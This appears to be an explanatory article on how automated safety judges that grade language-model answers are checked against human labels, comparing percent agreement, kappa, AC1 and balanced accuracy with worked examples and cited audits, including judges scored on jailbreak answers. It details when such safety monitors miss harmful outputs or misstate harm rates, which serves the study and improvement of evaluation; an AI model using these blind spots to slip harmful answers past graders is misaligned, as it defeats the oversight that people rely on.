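# Why automated safety judges disagree with humans differently across the models they grade

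## How an automated safety judge is checked against human labels

A safety judge is a language model or trained classifier that labels the answers of another model, called the graded model, as harmful or safe. Developers and researchers rely on judges because one evaluation can produce thousands of answers, more than people can read at a reasonable cost. The main result is the share of answers the judge flags as harmful, such as the success rate of a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards) or the unsafe-answer rate of a new release.

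To find out whether a judge can be trusted, researchers compare its labels with human labels on a sample of answers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, sampled 185 of 6,830 replies to harmful requests, taking five or six at random from each of 36 combinations of model and test configuration. Two annotators read the request, the answer and the scoring rubric, without knowing which model had written the answer or how the two automated judges had labelled it. The annotators agreed on whether the answer was unsafe in 182 of 183 cases. Compared with the human labels, one judge wrongly flagged six answers as unsafe and the other seven, and each missed one unsafe answer.

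Many of these checks produce a single number, the share of answers on which the judge and a human give the same label. That number depends on both the judge and the model being graded. A judge that matches people on 97% of one model's answers may match them on only 87% of another's.

### The two-by-two table

An answer with both a human label and a judge label falls into one of four cells. Take a graded model, Model A, whose answers are harmful 2% of the time, and suppose that people and the judge both label 10,000 of them:

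| | Human label: harmful | Human label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge label: harmful** | 140 (caught) | 196 (false alarms) |
| **Judge label: safe** | 60 (missed) | 9,604 (correctly passed) |

The left column holds the 200 answers that humans labeled harmful, so the base rate, the true share of harmful answers by human label, is 2%. The judge flags 140 of those 200, so its sensitivity is 0.70. It passes 9,604 of the 9,800 safe answers, so its specificity is 0.98, and it flags the other 2%, which is its false positive rate. The judge's labels match the human labels in two cells, 140 and 9,604, so percent agreement is 97.4%.

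Sensitivity uses only the left column, and specificity uses only the right. Percent agreement pools the columns in proportion to their size, so it changes with the share of a model's answers that are harmful.

### What the judge reports, and how often it agrees

Write p for the base rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The judge's flags come from harmful answers that it catches, a share p·Se of the total, and from safe answers that it flags by mistake, a share (1−p)·(1−Sp). The measured harm rate m is their sum:

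m = p·Se + (1−p)·(1−Sp)

Agreement swaps the false alarms for the safe answers that the judge passes:

agreement = p·Se + (1−p)·Sp

If the same judge grades 10,000 answers from Model B, 40% of which are harmful, it catches 2,800 of the harmful answers, misses 1,200, and wrongly flags 120 harmless ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 40% |
| Harm rate the judge reports | 3.4% | 29.2% |
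| Percent agreement | 97.4% | 86.8% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 42% | 96% |

Agreement drops by more than ten points even though the judge hasn't changed. Agreement is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the base rate of harmful answers. Since this judge is better at passing safe answers than at catching harmful ones, its agreement is 98% for a model that never produces harm and falls towards 70% as the share of harmful answers rises. A judge that was better at catching harmful answers would agree with people least on the safest models.

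High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the reported harm rate is accurate. The judge and the annotators almost always agree on Model A, but the judge overstates harm by about two-thirds. They disagree five times as often on Model B, but the judge understates harm by only a little over a quarter.

The last row of the table shows that most of Model A's flags are false alarms, which matters to anyone who reads the flagged answers one by one. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives a real example. If 1% of cases contained a clinical fault, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. If 5% did, 63% would be correct.

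Overcounting gives way to undercounting at the base rate where false alarms and misses cancel, that is, where (1−p)·(1−Sp) equals p·(1−Se). Solving for p gives

p* = (1−Sp) / [(1−Sp) + (1−Se)]

For the judge in the example, the reported rate of harm is correct when the base rate is 0.02 / 0.32, or 6.25%. Below that base rate the reported rate is too high, and above it too low. Even at exactly 6.25%, the judge still mislabels 375 answers in 10,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold while developing a formula for correcting judge scores.

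The crossover, the true violation rate at which a judge's misses and false alarms cancel out, varies widely between real judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives full counts for two judges tested at Meta on the same kind of task, with 1,000 samples that included 83 safety violations. The first judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second caught 47 and raised 69. They would have reported violation rates of 19.6% and 11.6%, when the true rate was 8.3%. Their crossovers are roughly 38% and 15%, so if a graded model had violations in a quarter of its answers, the first judge would overcount them and the second would undercount them.

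A judge's errors don't put two graded models in the wrong order if its error rates are the same for both and it does better than chance. Collot and colleagues show that, with equal error rates, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. In the example, that factor is 0.68, so the true gap of 38 points between Model A and Model B shrinks to 25.8. Collot and colleagues list the assumption of equal error rates among the limitations of their analysis.

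### When the error rates themselves change

A diagnostic test's error rates can vary with the patients being tested, and specialists have written about this for decades. In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that a study with too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice. Researchers now call this the spectrum effect. Medical textbooks nonetheless encourage the assumption that error rates are fixed properties of the test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a statistics primer for doctors, calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable" and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic.

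Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's accuracy can vary between populations. For many diseases, an underlying quantity such as blood glucose runs from clearly healthy to clearly ill. Doctors draw a line across this range, and the test measures the quantity with some error. That error can put someone on the wrong side of the line if they are close to it, but not if they are far away. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the ill are only just ill, and specificity on how many of the healthy are nearly ill. In simulations with 20% of people ill, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the population formed a single hump, compared with 98% and 99% when it formed two well-separated groups.

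In a more recent example, from tuberculosis testing, Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025) model a hypothetical swab test that detects bacteria in the airways above a fixed level (*Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*). Using estimates from earlier studies, they calculate that the test would find 33% of the tuberculosis that a laboratory culture can confirm in the general population, 55% among people who report a cough, and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms. The detection threshold is the same for each group, but people with worse symptoms tend to carry more bacteria, so more of them are above it.

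The effect does not appear everywhere, so it needs to be measured for each test. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of cases.

Harmful answers vary in degree. One model might respond to a dangerous request with complete instructions, while another gives a vague outline with warnings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how judges perform under adversarial attacks, uses a five-level scale. Level 5 is full compliance, and level 4 is an answer that largely complies but adds doubts, disclaimers or a fictional frame. Answers at level 3 or above all count as harmful, so they go in the same column of the two-by-two table.

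Suppose a judge catches 95% of full compliance but only 50% of partial compliance. Model C's harmful answers are 80% full compliance, and Model D's are 20%. The judge's sensitivity on each is

Model C: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86

Model D: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.59

If both models are harmful 20% of the time and specificity stays at 0.98, the judge reports 18.8% for Model C and 13.4% for Model D, though human labels would show the same rate for both. Unlike the gap between Models A and B, this one is not due to a difference in base rates.

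The 95% and 50% are invented, but there is some evidence that cases in the middle of the range are harder to judge. *ReasoningShield* (2025) presents a classifier that sorts the written reasoning of language models into three classes. Its F1 score (an average of sensitivity and the share of flags that are correct) was 93.0% for safe material, 91.9% for harmful material and 82.4% for the "potentially harmful" class in between. In *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety benchmark for Bangla, two judges labelled whether the graded model had complied in each of 24,267 answers, and their labels matched for only 48.2% of them. They disagreed mainly because they applied the yes-or-no label differently to partial and redirecting answers.

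Graded models differ in how harmful their unsafe answers are. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests outright, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to give whatever part of an answer is safe. On prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A language model graded the severity, and severity is not quite the same as completeness. Still, if mild harm is harder to catch, a fixed judge will miss a larger share of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers and make the improvement look bigger than it was. Some of the improvement was surely real, since human reviewers who compared answers about illicit behaviour also rated GPT-5 Thinking safer, at 0.90 against 0.85.

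Specificity can change for the same reason. A flat refusal is easy to recognize as safe, but a long answer that discusses a dangerous subject without giving real help is easy to flag by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals and 10% of such discussions, its false positive rate is 1.9% for a model whose safe answers are 90% refusals and 9.1% for a model whose safe answers are 10% refusals. When harm is rare, this difference affects the measured harm rate much more than sensitivity does. If 2% of answers are harmful, the drop in sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.59 lowers the measured rate by about half a percentage point, while the higher false positive rate raises it by seven points.

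Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found that their judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tended to label safe answers as unsafe. A few of the systems they tested also appeared safer under attack than without it, and they do not rule out the judges' behaviour as one explanation.

If a judge's error rates differ between two models, it can rank them in the wrong order. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a judge marks outputs as pass or fail with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The new version of a system truly passes 65% of the time, two percentage points more than the old one. If the judge's sensitivity is three points lower on the new version's outputs, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points.

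### Telling the two causes apart

Percent agreement with human labels can change because the judge has become worse or only because the base rate of unsafe responses is different. Sensitivity and specificity, calculated separately for each graded model, can show which happened.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests six judges on two human-labelled datasets. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 answers from four older models and 95.2% of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. The published percentages imply that annotators counted just over half of the 400 answers as at least partly successful jailbreaks, against 22% of the GPT-4o mini answers. JADES had a sensitivity of about 90% on the older models and 92% on GPT-4o mini, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.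 If the error rates had stayed the same, the lower base rate would have raised agreement from 92.3% to about 93.4%. The rest of the increase comes from slightly better error rates on GPT-4o mini, which could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

The F1 score, however, fell from 92.5% to 89.3%. Mu acknowledges the class imbalance but also takes such drops as a sign that the GPT-4o mini answers, which include no plain refusals, are harder to classify. JADES's error rates don't support that explanation. JADES classified both harmful and safe answers at least as accurately as in the other set, and its F1 fell because there were fewer harmful answers.

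This comparison needs enough harmful answers from each model, and a safe model produces few. Among a thousand human-labelled answers from Model A, about 20 would be harmful. If the judge catches 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 48% to 85%, so it could plausibly miss anywhere from 15% to 52% of harmful answers. The 185-answer audit in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* is also too small, with only five or six answers for each combination of model and configuration, far too few to estimate error rates for any one combination.

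### The human label as a reference

All these quantities are calculated as if the human label were correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that annotators agree or that an agreed procedure has resolved their disagreements. Mu prefers to describe a judge's "agreement" with people rather than its "correctness", because annotators make mistakes too. The three annotators who labelled the 400-answer dataset had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.823, where alpha measures agreement corrected for chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

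Some disagreements reflect differences in policy rather than mistakes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of safety classifiers, introduces a "controversial" label for content that reasonable policies would treat differently. The classifiers count such content as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

The choice of reference also affects how accurate the judge appears. Among people who seek care, the swab test that Kendall and colleagues describe has a sensitivity of 68% against laboratory culture, but 80% against a molecular test that itself misses the mildest cases. Similarly, a looser or stricter definition of harm can move borderline answers from one column of the table to the other. The base rate, sensitivity and specificity may then all change even if the safety judge's labels stay the same.

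## What percent agreement, kappa and other statistics say about the same judge

The example judge matched people on 97.4% of Model A's answers and 86.8% of Model B's, although its sensitivity was 0.70 and its specificity 0.98 on both. Statisticians have known for decades that percent agreement depends on how common each label is, and have proposed several replacements. Four appear regularly in work on language-model judges: Cohen's kappa, the prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK), Gwet's AC1 and Youden's J. These statistics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same set of labels.

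### Four formulas and one judge

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. It compares the agreement that two raters reach with the agreement they would reach by chance, if each kept using the labels at the same rate but ignored what the other did. If people label a share p of answers harmful and the judge flags a share m, chance agreement is

e = p·m + (1−p)·(1−m)

and, with a for the observed agreement,

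kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On Model A, people label 2% of answers harmful and the judge flags 3.36%, so the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.02 × 0.0336 + 0.98 × 0.9664, or 0.948. The judge's 97.4% agreement is about halfway from there to 100%, so kappa is 0.51. On Model B, the judge's agreement is lower, at 86.8%, but chance agreement is only 0.542, so kappa is higher, at 0.71.

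PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, has the same form but fixes chance agreement at one half, whatever the labels look like. The formula reduces to

PABAK = 2a − 1

This only stretches percent agreement onto a scale from −1 to 1, so PABAK ranks judges exactly as percent agreement does.

AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet developed in the early 2000s, keeps the form of kappa and replaces e with a different term. Write π for the average of the two raters' harmful rates, (p + m)/2. Then

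g = 2π(1−π)

AC1 = (a − g) / (1 − g)

The term g is largest, at 0.5, when the two labels are equally common, and falls towards zero as one label's share approaches 100%. For Model A, g is 0.05, whereas kappa's chance term was 0.95.

Youden's J comes from a 1950 paper on diagnostic tests and has no chance term:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A second judge makes a useful comparison. It labels every answer "safe" without reading it.

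| | Example judge, Model A | Example judge, Model B | Always "safe", Model A | Always "safe", Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 97.4% | 86.8% | 98.0% | 60.0% |
| PABAK | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| AC1 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

The example judge scores higher on Model A by percent agreement, PABAK and AC1, but higher on Model B by kappa. Its error rates are identical on the two models, but J is the only one of these statistics that is the same for both.

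On Model A, the judge that never reads anything scores slightly higher than the example judge on percent agreement, PABAK and AC1. A developer who used any of these three statistics to choose a judge for a very safe model would pick the useless one, which scores zero on both kappa and J.

Kappa and J are closely related. With the human label as the reference, a little algebra turns the formula for kappa into

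kappa = 2p(1−p)·J / (p + m − 2pm)

Kappa is therefore zero whenever J is zero, so either can be used to detect a judge that always answers "safe". When J is not zero, kappa also depends on p and m. For the example judge, kappa is 0.06 when 0.1% of answers are harmful, 0.24 at 0.5% and 0.51 at Model A's 2%. It peaks at about 0.74 when 20% of answers are harmful, then declines. Many papers describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". On that scale, the same judge would have moderate agreement with humans on Model A and substantial agreement on Model B.

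### The kappa paradox

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described cases in which two raters almost always agree but kappa is close to zero. This became known as the kappa paradox, and Model A is a mild example of it.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a severe example of low kappa despite high agreement. Two raters judge whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both say yes for 118 people, they disagree about seven, and they never both say no. Percent agreement is 94.4%, kappa is −0.02, and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the low kappa plainly inconsistent with the data and argues that two such raters should score high on reliability. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a similar case in which all the agreements are on one label, kappa is again negative, and AC1 almost equals percent agreement.

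Suppose the labels in the example are about safety, with "yes" meaning safe, and one rater is an automated judge and the other a person. Whichever rater is the judge, it missed every harmful answer in the sample, and every answer it flagged was a false alarm. A kappa near zero is a fair description of that judge. The sample has at most five harmful answers, which is too few to show that the judge is worthless, but it contains no evidence that the judge can recognise harm.

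Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox. When two pairs of raters have the same percent agreement, kappa can be higher for the pair that uses the labels at different rates. Suppose people label 20 of 100 answers harmful. One judge flags 20 answers and is right about ten of them. A second judge flags 40, including all 20 that people labeled harmful. Both judges agree with people on 80 answers, but kappa is 0.38 for the first judge, which flags as many answers as people do, and 0.55 for the second, which flags twice as many.

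This seems wrong if the aim is to measure how much harm there is, but reasonable if it is to tell harmful answers from safe ones. The judge that flags 40 answers misses no harmful answers and has a J of 0.75, against 0.38 for the other judge.

### The case for AC1, and the reply

Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the right label and gives it, or doesn't know and picks one of the two labels at random with equal probability. Two raters can then agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and in those cases they agree half the time. Gwet argues that kappa is flawed because it treats every rating as a possible source of chance agreement, even when the raters were certain about nearly all of them.

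Nobody can observe which ratings were coin flips, so Gwet estimates their share from the labels. Coin flips would push the labels towards an even split, so a lopsided set of labels suggests few coin flips. The estimate is 4π(1−π), which is 1 for an even split and near 0 for a lopsided one. The chance term in AC1 is half of this estimate.

Gwet then tested the statistics in simulations where 95% of people had the trait and raters behaved as the model assumes, guessing by coin flip on 5% or 20% of cases. Kappa was 32% to 60% below the true reliability, while AC1 was always within about 2% of it. AC1 also varied much less from sample to sample. With 100 people rated and both raters guessing 5% of the time, its standard deviation was about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for kappa.

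Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that Gwet defined the "true reliability" in this comparison within the coin-flip model, so a statistic built on that model naturally lands closer to it. Their main point concerns AC1's chance term, 2π(1−π), which is the probability that two raters *disagree* if they label independently and each says "harmful" at rate π. AC1 thus measures observed agreement against expected disagreement, whereas kappa measures it against expected agreement. As a result, when one label becomes rarer and observed agreement stays fixed, AC1 rises and kappa falls.

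In Vach and Gerke's extreme case, two raters each give the more common label to 90% of items. Each gives the rarer label to only 10%, so they can disagree on at most 20% of items. When they disagree that often, and so agree on 80%, AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

The coin-flip model describes most automated judges poorly. It implies that a rater's sensitivity equals its specificity, since a random guess is equally likely to be wrong about a harmful answer or a safe one. But the example judge misses 30% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only 2% of safe ones. The judge that always answers "safe" never guesses at random, yet it is wrong about every harmful answer. Under the AC1 formula, lopsided labels indicate certainty, but a judge that systematically misses harm also produces lopsided labels.

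Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, measured the difference using simulated annotators. Some ignored the items and applied a label at random, at a fixed rate. When that rate was 20% or 80%, AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36, while a kappa-type statistic stayed at about zero. Other annotators gave the right label except for a mistake on one decision in ten. When the label's true rate went from 50% to 20%, the kappa-type statistic fell from 0.63 to 0.52 and AC1 rose from 0.65 to 0.71. PABAK didn't change, but only because these annotators were equally likely to err on either label. Gwet's paper shows that percent agreement depends on prevalence when sensitivity and specificity differ, and so does PABAK.

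A score of zero means something different for each statistic. Menzner and Leidner don't name a best one, but they advise researchers to choose one before seeing which gives the most favorable result.

The choice of statistic makes a large difference on real labels. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles*, had four small language models look for 15 topics in 77,175 Reddit posts from forums on eating disorders, diet and fitness. "Fear of certain foods" had the highest AC1, 0.946, but one of the lowest values of Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), 0.300. "Physical exercise" had the highest kappa, 0.730, and a middling AC1, 0.832. The two statistics imply that the models agreed on about 95% of labels for feared foods, which they marked present about 4% of the time, and on about 90% for exercise, which they marked present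 about 26% of the time. Qiu and colleagues prefer AC1 for rare topics, but a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the models are most dependable on feared foods, when they mostly agree that a post doesn't mention them.

Researchers who study judges have cited the paradox as a reason to omit kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tests whether judges prefer answers with citations even when the content is the same. Two annotators checked 200 natural pairs of answers to confirm that they were equivalent, and agreed on 92% of them. Zhao and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.840 and an AC1 of 0.918 instead of kappa, which they say collapses when one label dominates. Both annotators chose "equivalent" for 183 pairs, so all but one of their 184 agreements were on the common label. With two labels, kappa would have been about 0.1 at most. The collapse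 does no harm here, because Zhao and colleagues needed to know that the pairs were equivalent, and the count of 183 out of 200 shows that directly. Neither AC1 nor kappa would show whether the annotators could spot a pair that wasn't equivalent.

AC1 values are also easy to misread. Vach and Gerke point out that *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) applied Landis and Koch's verbal scale to AC1, and that many others followed. AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa, often by a lot, so switching statistics can turn "moderate" agreement into "almost perfect" without any change in the raters' labels. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives radiologists the same warning.

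Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 has a role of its own, with its own scale. AC1 seems unfit to be the main statistic for checking a safety judge, because it doesn't expose a judge that always answers "safe". Kappa does, but it isn't comparable between graded models with different base rates.

### Twenty-one judges and a universal gap

The largest recent comparison of percent agreement and kappa comes from Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 21 language models from nine providers as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. The task was to pick the better of two answers. They used three benchmarks:

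- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that human experts had labelled by preference
- JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled for objective correctness
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer

Norman and colleagues found that every judge had a lower kappa than percent agreement, which they call exact match. The gap averaged 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, 0.511, with an exact match of 84.9%. They call the gap "kappa deflation" and present its universality as one of their main findings.

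No other result was possible. Subtracting kappa from observed agreement gives

a − kappa = e·(1−a) / (1−e)

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so kappa never exceeds percent agreement. The two are equal only if agreement is perfect or chance agreement is zero. Norman and colleagues acknowledge that the gap follows mathematically from Cohen's correction, and say their contribution is measuring its size.

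The gap between percent agreement and kappa depends only on chance agreement and how often the judge is wrong. Norman and colleagues attribute the differences in this gap between benchmarks to chance agreement. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B or tie) in balanced proportions, and they argue that this balance raises chance agreement and so widens the gap.

Their own figures make it possible to test this, because the formula for kappa can be turned around to recover chance agreement:

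e = (a − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

Across all 21 judges, this gives an average of about 0.70 on MT-Bench, 0.55 on JudgeBench and 0.53 on RewardBench. Elsewhere in the paper, Norman and colleagues put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which is correct for three balanced labels. But at that level, a judge with 85% agreement would have a kappa of 0.78, a gap of 7.5 points.

Balanced labels lower chance agreement, so the explanation also has the direction wrong. Two raters who use two labels equally often agree by chance half the time, and with three labels a third of the time. If both use one label 90% of the time, they agree by chance on at least 80% of items. *Measuring agreement among several raters* similarly notes that kappa is higher when raters use all categories about equally often.

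A more likely reason for the large gap on MT-Bench is that the two statistics cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculate exact match only on items where the human label is not a tie. If their kappa includes the ties, a judge that rarely declares a tie will disagree with the human label on most of those items. Suppose that a fifth of human labels are ties, that the rest split evenly between A and B, and that a judge never answers "tie" and matches people on 85% of the rest. Its agreement over all items is 68%, and chance agreement is 40%, far below 70%. Kappa is then 0.47, which is 38 points below the exact match of 85%. That is almost exactly the average gap that Norman and colleagues found.

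The exact match and kappa figures for JudgeBench also can't both have been calculated over the same items. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of the human labels and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%. Two judges this close to the same labels must use each label at nearly the same rate, so their chance agreement can differ by at most eight points. The published figures imply chance agreement of 0.77 for one and 0.65 for the other, which are 12 points apart.

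Implied chance agreement is almost the same for JudgeBench and RewardBench, and close to the 0.5 expected with two balanced labels. The gap between percent agreement and kappa is larger on JudgeBench because the judges made more errors there. When chance agreement is 0.5, this gap equals the share of items the judge gets wrong. The 21 judges were wrong on about 21% of JudgeBench items and 9% of RewardBench items, close to the gaps of 24 and 10 points.

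So the gap doesn't measure how much people have overrated judges, but correcting for chance does help in interpreting individual scores. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 66.4% of JudgeBench labels and had a kappa of 0.28. The agreement figure might look fair on its own, but random guessing would get 50%.

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa, or the closely related Krippendorff's alpha, as the main statistic to report for any judge, but one of their technical notes shows why kappa needs care. The standard way of loading RewardBench always puts the better answer in position A, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is exactly zero for every judge, however accurate. After they shuffled the positions, kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. The same problem arises in safety grading when the graded model never produces a harmful answer. If a judge wrongly flags even one of that model's answers, kappa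 is zero, even if the judge is excellent.

### Balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues at Meta argue that the debate over chance correction is irrelevant when human labels serve as the reference. Kappa and similar statistics measure how consistently two raters label the same items, without taking either as the reference. A developer choosing a judge wants to know how accurate it is against the human labels, and especially whether it will preserve differences between the models it grades.

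Their derivation starts from the measured harm rate. Collecting the terms with p in them turns the earlier formula into a straight line:

m = (1−Sp) + J·p

The line starts at the false positive rate, which is the rate the judge reports for a model that never does harm, and rises with slope J. The starting point cancels out when two graded models are compared, so the measured gap between Models A and B is the true gap multiplied by J, which is 0.68 for the example judge.

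Collot and colleagues recommend reporting Youden's J as balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1)/2. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J, runs from 0 to 1 and is available in standard software. The example judge scores 0.84 on both models, and the judge that always answers "safe" scores 0.5.

They back the argument with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three candidate judges and five graded models. The researchers score the judges on a labelled sample, choose the best by some statistic, and then check whether that judge ranks the five models most accurately. The chosen judge did so 75.2% of the time when they used balanced accuracy, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels), 67.5% for percent agreement and 61.7% for F1. When harmful examples were very rare in the labelled sample,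 the loss in ranking accuracy from choosing by percent agreement more than doubled. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labelled examples, extra labels made little difference.

The simulated conditions favour J in some respects. The simulation drew each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than chance. The judges also differed from one another much more than those a developer would normally consider. The graded models' true violation rates ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged about 25%, far above the rates of a well-trained model on ordinary prompts. The simulation did not include kappa among the statistics it compared.

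Case 1 in the same paper is more realistic. It involves the two Meta judges from the previous section. Call the one that caught more violations Judge X and the other Judge Y. Their counts give the following, including several statistics that Collot and colleagues don't report:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Percent agreement | 84.7% | 89.5% |
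| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Reported violation rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Judge Y scores higher on percent agreement, F1, kappa and AC1. Judge X scores higher on balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues call Judge X the correct choice. Yet Judge X reports more than twice the true violation rate, while Judge Y overstates it by 40%. A developer who wanted to publish the model's violation rate without correcting it would get a much more accurate figure from Judge Y.

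Both results follow from the straight line. Judge X has the steeper slope, but its line starts at 14.5%, compared with 7.5% for Judge Y. If a new version of the model cut the true violation rate from 8.3% to 3.3%, Judge X would show a drop of 3.1 points and Judge Y a drop of 2.5, so Judge X preserves more of the difference in points.

Developers often describe improvements as percentages, though, and this reverses the order of the judges. The true reduction is 60%. Judge Y would show a 21% reduction and Judge X only 16%, because Judge X's many false alarms inflate its starting figure.

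A higher J does not always make a judge better, even at detecting a difference. False alarms add random variation as well as a constant offset, and that variation makes the difference harder to detect. The number of answers needed to detect a small change is roughly proportional to m(1−m)/J². At a true rate of 2%, Judge Y needs about 8% fewer answers than Judge X, despite its lower J. At 8.3%, the numbers they need are within 2% of each other, and at 40%, Judge Y needs 30% more. For the rare harms that matter in many safety evaluations, specificity therefore deserves more weight than balanced accuracy gives it.

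The argument also relies on a judge's error rates being the same on every graded model. They might not be, because language models sometimes favour answers from themselves or from related models, as Collot and colleagues point out. That can distort the comparison whichever statistic the developer used to choose the judge. The simulation can't test this, because it gives every judge fixed error rates.

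### Matching the statistic to the question

| Question | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| How often will a reviewer agree with the judge on this model's answers? | Percent agreement, next to the score of a judge that always answers "safe" |
| Do two human annotators apply the rubric consistently? | Kappa, with the full two-by-two table |
| Can the judge tell harmful answers from safe ones at all? | Youden's J or balanced accuracy |
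| Which judge best preserves a difference, in points, between two models? | Youden's J, if error rates are the same on both |
| Is the reported harm rate right? | Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate together |
| How many of the flagged answers are really harmful? | The share of flags that are correct |

The table omits AC1 and PABAK because they add no information beyond percent agreement and the two-by-two table. Papers that report them should also give the number of answers that both raters labelled harmful, since either statistic can be high even when that number is zero.

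Youden's J is only as precise as the estimate of sensitivity used to calculate it. A random sample of 1,000 answers from Model A contains about 20 harmful ones, so J could lie anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.83. Percent agreement from the same sample would be accurate to within about one percentage point, because it hardly depends on the harmful answers.

One remedy is to add extra harmful answers to the test set and label them. Suppose the set is half harmful and half safe, and the judge's error rates stay the same. Percent agreement is then 84%, equal to balanced accuracy. Kappa, PABAK and J are all 0.68, and AC1 is 0.69. This removes most of the disagreement among the statistics, but the new percent agreement and kappa apply only to that set. On Model A's ordinary answers they would still be 97.4% and 0.51. Sensitivity and specificity apply to both sets, provided that the added answers are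 harmful in the same ways, and to the same degree, as the harmful answers Model A produces.

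## A human audit of 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, compares four judges on answers that models gave under adversarial attack. Exactly half the answers in the test set are harmful, so differences in base rate can't explain why a judge agrees with people more on one graded model than on another. Accuracy varied between graded models and was often close to 50%, so Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges in this setting do little better than a coin flip. But another judge had already flagged every one of these answers as harmful, which makes them much harder to classify than a model's ordinary output. The set also excludes any harmful answers that the other judge missed.

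### Choosing and labelling the answers

Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from the 400 in the test set of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They gave these requests to four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B. They prompted the models in five ways, using the plain request and four attack methods.

StrongREJECT, a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, then screened the answers, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. Schwinn and colleagues explain that most attempts to get harmful content fail, and that one method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so labelling the unflagged answers would have spent most of the budget on obvious refusals.

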